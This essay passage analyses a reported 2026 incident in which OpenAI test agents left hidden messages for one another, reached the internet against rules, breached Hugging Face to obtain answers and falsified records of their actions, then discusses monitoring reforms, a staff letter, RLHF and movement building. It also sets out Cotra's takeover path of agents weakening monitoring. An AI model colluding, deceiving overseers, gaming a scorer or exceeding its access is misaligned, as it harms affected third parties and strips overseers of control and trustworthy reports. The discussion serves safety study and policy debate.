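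The third assumption concerned monitoring. OpenAI had software that checks models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but didn't run it on these tests. It had focused on training runs and on models its own staff used, which it considered riskier. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging for the researchers who developed them, because the misbehaviour was real and nobody had designed it to be detectable. But OpenAI had used the incident to improve the monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour, so the test was easier than it would have been in July. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found small, fairly obvious falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts, and couldn't rule out subtler ones.

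### Eight weeks before anyone acted

An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, and by late May an internal team had noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access. In early July, after an outage, OpenAI's security staff removed some of the agents' access and rebuilt the affected service, and the tests resumed. The leaders of that response didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

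So OpenAI had the relevant feedback for about eight weeks before anyone who could stop the tests understood it. A faster or more accurate test would not have helped much, because the information hadn't reached the right people. An organiser has the same problem if her student volunteers know that a course is putting people off but never tell her.

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it immediately halted work in which its leading models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. By 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It now required monitoring whenever it trained or tested its more capable models with tools. If staff could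 not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

A month is much shorter than the two and a half years Karnofsky took to conclude that a single danger threshold was a mistake. But these are OpenAI's descriptions of its own reforms, which Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to assess.

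### From one breach to the risk of catastrophe

Even the investigators found the breach hard to interpret. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) listed five things she had got wrong beforehand. For example, she had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately and wanted to steal the answers. The team discovered the falsified records only on its second-to-last day at OpenAI. The team had too much material to read, so it relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that these agents had misled it.

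Compared with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, the incident nevertheless felt to Cotra "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. She reasoned that another jump of this size in scale, cooperation and deceptiveness could lead agents to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They might then bring newer models into it, weaken the company's monitoring, and gain control as staff handed over more of the work. She expects agents to be able to set up such an operation within about six months.

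The 50% is her judgement of how far the agents had come along a path whose later stages nobody has observed. A reader offered a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete a task and found that communicating and hiding information helped. The evidence fits parts of both accounts. The agents divided up the work, and some agents sacrificed their own results to help the others, which supports Cotra's concern about cooperation. But they also got in one another's way, and many worked for days to satisfy a check that was not in OpenAI's scorer.

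A frightening incident can be weak evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that we think there is a 10% chance that AI is heading for catastrophe. If a breach like this was 90% likely in that case and 60% likely otherwise, it should raise our estimate only to about 14%. If it was only 10% likely otherwise, our estimate should rise to 50%. To choose between 60% and 10%, we would need to know how often developers have such breaches and still avoid catastrophe, and we have no completed cases to count.

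OpenAI and the official investigators agreed to leave out the questions that would have helped most: whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model attacks the surrounding systems during such an exercise. It found that the rate can be more than 100 times lower when the model has the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers use. Customers may face much less danger than the breach suggests, but a model whose conduct depends so heavily on its instructions might behave badly in another unfamiliar setting.

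It will also be hard to tell whether the reforms have worked. If OpenAI sees no similar breach next year, its models may have become either safer or better at hiding. Cotra points out that these agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and made little effort to hide from people.

### A letter in the same weeks

On 28 July, twelve days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach and a week after OpenAI took responsibility, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford, who warned of the "meta trap" in 2015 and now heads policy at the AI Policy Network, said the signers he had talked to "don't want a pause" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers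 across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

The organisers of a letter like this get quick feedback from signatures, which had reached 1,224 by the following day. But they can raise that number by softening the wording. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi thinks the letter was about as explicit as it could be while still attracting so many prominent people. He also reproduces a complaint from Nate Soares of MIRI that phrases such as "emerging risks" let readers think of today's security problems when the signers may mean human extinction. Organisers can't tell from the number of signatures which of these the signers were worried about.

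OpenAI paused some of its training in the same weeks, and an organiser might be tempted to credit the letter.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI traces the breach to its own agents and says so publicly |
| 28 July | Employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
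| 7 August | OpenAI says that Astra, an unreleased model, may have critical hacking ability |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has held a two-week training pause |

The dates suggest that the letter doesn't deserve all the credit. OpenAI halted some work as soon as it discovered what its agents had done. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause training. According to Axios, the pause came before a podcast interview that Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, dates to 28 July, the day the letter appeared. But the letter's organisers had to draft it and gather signatures before publishing it, so they may already have been influencing their colleagues. The letter could also have affected how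 long OpenAI kept the restrictions in place.

The pause may also have had other causes. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) covers OpenAI's concern about Astra, a model that had no part in the breach. OpenAI has also described the pause as acting on its commitment to slow or stop work that it can't adequately safeguard, so governance researchers who had urged companies to make such commitments could claim some credit too.

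The reforms seem to respond mainly to the breach. OpenAI improved its agents' isolation and extended its monitoring, the safeguards that had failed, whereas the letter was about automated AI research and asked for government help. OpenAI's explanation of the pause mentions the breach and Astra but not the letter. This is imperfect evidence, because a company might prefer to say it acted on its own findings rather than under pressure from its staff. OpenAI's public support for the letter is also weak evidence that the letter persuaded it, since Altman said the company had helped shape the wording.

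The breach may in turn have helped the letter gain signatures. One OpenAI employee who signed it referred to recent events, while others wrote about the speed of AI research in general. According to figures Zvi reproduces, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's. If alarm about the breach had been the main reason for signing, we might expect a higher share at OpenAI, which was responsible for it. But Anthropic's staff may have been more worried to begin with, and their chief executive also signed.

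Better records could separate some of these effects. Dated drafts and sign-up lists would show how much support the letter had before 16 July. Minutes of OpenAI's meetings would show which restrictions managers had agreed before they knew about the letter, and whether anyone mentioned it when they discussed extending the pause. A comparison with companies that had many signers but no breach would help less, because everyone in the industry had read about Hugging Face. The signers were addressing the government, so researchers could also check whether officials began work on the requested tools and what reason they gave. The organisers could have recorded, before publishing, what they expected officials to do with and without the letter.

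Even with complete records, we might not find a single effect for the letter, because its effect could depend on whether there was also a breach. Suppose the government had a 2% chance of building the tools with neither a letter nor a breach, 5% with the letter alone, 20% with the breach alone, and 50% with both. The letter then added 3 percentage points without a breach and 30 with one. Someone deciding whether to organise another letter would need to know which situation she was in. She would also have to separate what the letter caused from what it revealed. Zvi said the letter made him more hopeful partly because it showed that such a letter could get this much support, but that support may have predated the letter.

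### Did training on human feedback do harm?

Looking back over a much longer period doesn't make causes easier to separate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the ones they preferred. Paul Christiano and other alignment researchers at OpenAI developed it for language models as a first step towards supervising AI whose work people can't easily check. RLHF also made chatbots much more useful, and ChatGPT's success brought many billions of dollars into AI. The researchers may therefore have hastened the danger they were trying to prevent.

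Christiano defended the work in 2023. *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) quotes his argument that ChatGPT would have had a "very similar" effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. He also argued that avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang, a stock of easy improvements that developers haven't yet made. He thought people would then have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been slower at first but faster and more abrupt later.

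Richard Ngo, who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, doubts both arguments. He responds to the first by citing OpenAI's finding that people preferred answers from a small model trained with RLHF to those from a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. He reads this as a comparison with a version of GPT-3 that had already learned from good examples. If he is right, the finding is a direct answer to Christiano. He adds that Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which he says had no RLHF, behaved erratically. Neither case shows how many people would have used ChatGPT without RLHF, because the people rating answers were not ordinary customers and Bing differed from ChatGPT in other ways.

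He also describes how the work spread between companies. Geoffrey Irving, who had proposed debate as an alignment method, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he started its first large language model and then led work on a chatbot trained with RLHF. Anthropic's first paper presented building a general language assistant as a way to study alignment. In Ngo's account, researchers at all three companies defended their work by saying that someone else would do it anyway, although the most likely alternative was another group worried about AI.

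This makes the counterfactual especially hard to assess. Suppose each company would have released a popular chatbot within three months of the others. Each could truthfully say that it had brought chatbots forward by at most three months, though all three together might have brought them forward by years. Each could therefore disclaim nearly all the blame, the reverse of Shah's example of Alice, whose five funders could each claim all the credit.

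The overhang argument depends on what would have happened after a slower start. Suppose RLHF brought useful chatbots forward by twelve months. If Christiano is right, progress without it would largely have caught up later, so dangerous AI might arrive only two months sooner, and researchers would have ten more months before then to study capable models. If progress started earlier but continued at the same rate, dangerous AI would arrive twelve months sooner and researchers would gain no extra time. If early progress also speeds up later progress, dangerous AI would arrive more than twelve months sooner and researchers would lose time. The launch of ChatGPT fits all three possibilities equally well.

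To defend his position, Christiano would need to show that something other than methods and investment, such as chip supply, would have limited progress later. Ngo thinks this has become much harder to believe. People in AI safety have argued for speeding up one contribution to progress after another, each time assuming that some other shortage would hold AI back. So much money has now gone into AI that even hardware supply may not be a firm limit. Ngo also complains that a defender can always imagine a history worse than the real one.

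Ngo would need to show how much later chatbots would have appeared if the alignment researchers hadn't contributed to the technology, and that the delay would have made the world safer. He gives a good deal of evidence that they did contribute, but much less about the delay. He says he isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world. His firmer claim is that people who tend to achieve the opposite of their stated goals shouldn't have great power, which is a judgement about conduct and doesn't require him to estimate the total effect.

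### The founding of the laboratories

Movement building faces a similar charge. A commenter on Bergal's case for capacity-building argued that, loosely speaking, earlier efforts to spread concern about AI risk led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought movement building has probably done much more harm than good so far if we count those companies, though he wasn't sure we should. The connection is at least plausible. According to Ngo, Shane Legg gave talks warning about the risks before he co-founded DeepMind.

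Bergal answered that anyone who blames movement building for speeding up the creation of these companies must also credit it with the wider movement to prevent catastrophes from AI. She thinks that without that movement, the companies' technology would have arrived somewhat later, but in a world that understood the dangers less and had less time to prepare usefully. She doesn't believe the delay would have been long enough to make up for this. She also expects new programmes to affect the speed of AI development much less than the early ones did, because so many people now invest in AI for other reasons.

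Another participant agreed that benefits and costs should be defined equally broadly, but still found it plausible that the net effect was negative. He thought the effect depended on the kind of movement building: programmes that mostly send people to places where they are rewarded for building more powerful AI tend to do harm, while those that put people in a position to help others understand the situation tend to do good.

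Whether a set of programmes does more good than harm can depend on which indirect effects we count. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the programmes do 10 units of good through the people they train and 1 unit of harm through those who go on to make AI more capable, for a total of +9. If we also count 60 units of harm for helping to found the companies, the total is −51. If we then count the good done through the wider movement, which might be 30 units or 100, the total becomes −21 or +49. Bergal is right that the −51 is unfair, because it includes indirect harm but leaves out indirect good. However, her argument doesn't establish whether to add 30 or 100.

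Career data can't settle the question either. One participant in the discussion imagined 10,000 people working on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, and a programme that adds 500 to each group. The ratio improves from 10 to 1 to 7 to 1, even though half of the recruits went into capabilities. This is reassuring if safety depends on the ratio, but less so if the 500 capabilities recruits bring dangerous AI closer, or if one of them founds a company that hires thousands more. MATS's comparison of alumni in safety and capabilities jobs would miss that founder's larger effect, because it counts her the same as a junior engineer.

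To prove the charge, critics would have to show that without the movement, the founders would not have started these companies or found work on similar projects, and that no one else would have built comparable AI at about the same time. They would also have to show that the added speed did more harm than the movement did good. Bergal would have to show that the field's research, policies and public warnings depended on the movement, and that people would have wasted most of the extra time if AI had come later. She offers her intuition about the world without the movement. About sixteen years after DeepMind's founding and about nine after the early RLHF work, neither side of either dispute can yet show whether the total effect was good or bad.

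The two disputes also overlap. Some of the researchers who developed RLHF came to it through their concern about AI risk, so a critic who blames research for ChatGPT and then blames movement building for recruiting the researchers counts the same harm twice. Given the history of "alignment research", Ngo no longer thinks it is reliably good for the world, so he doesn't think promoting the field broadly is defensible. An organiser who disagrees with him about RLHF could reasonably keep recruiting for the same research, and her alumni's careers would look the same whether she or Ngo was right.
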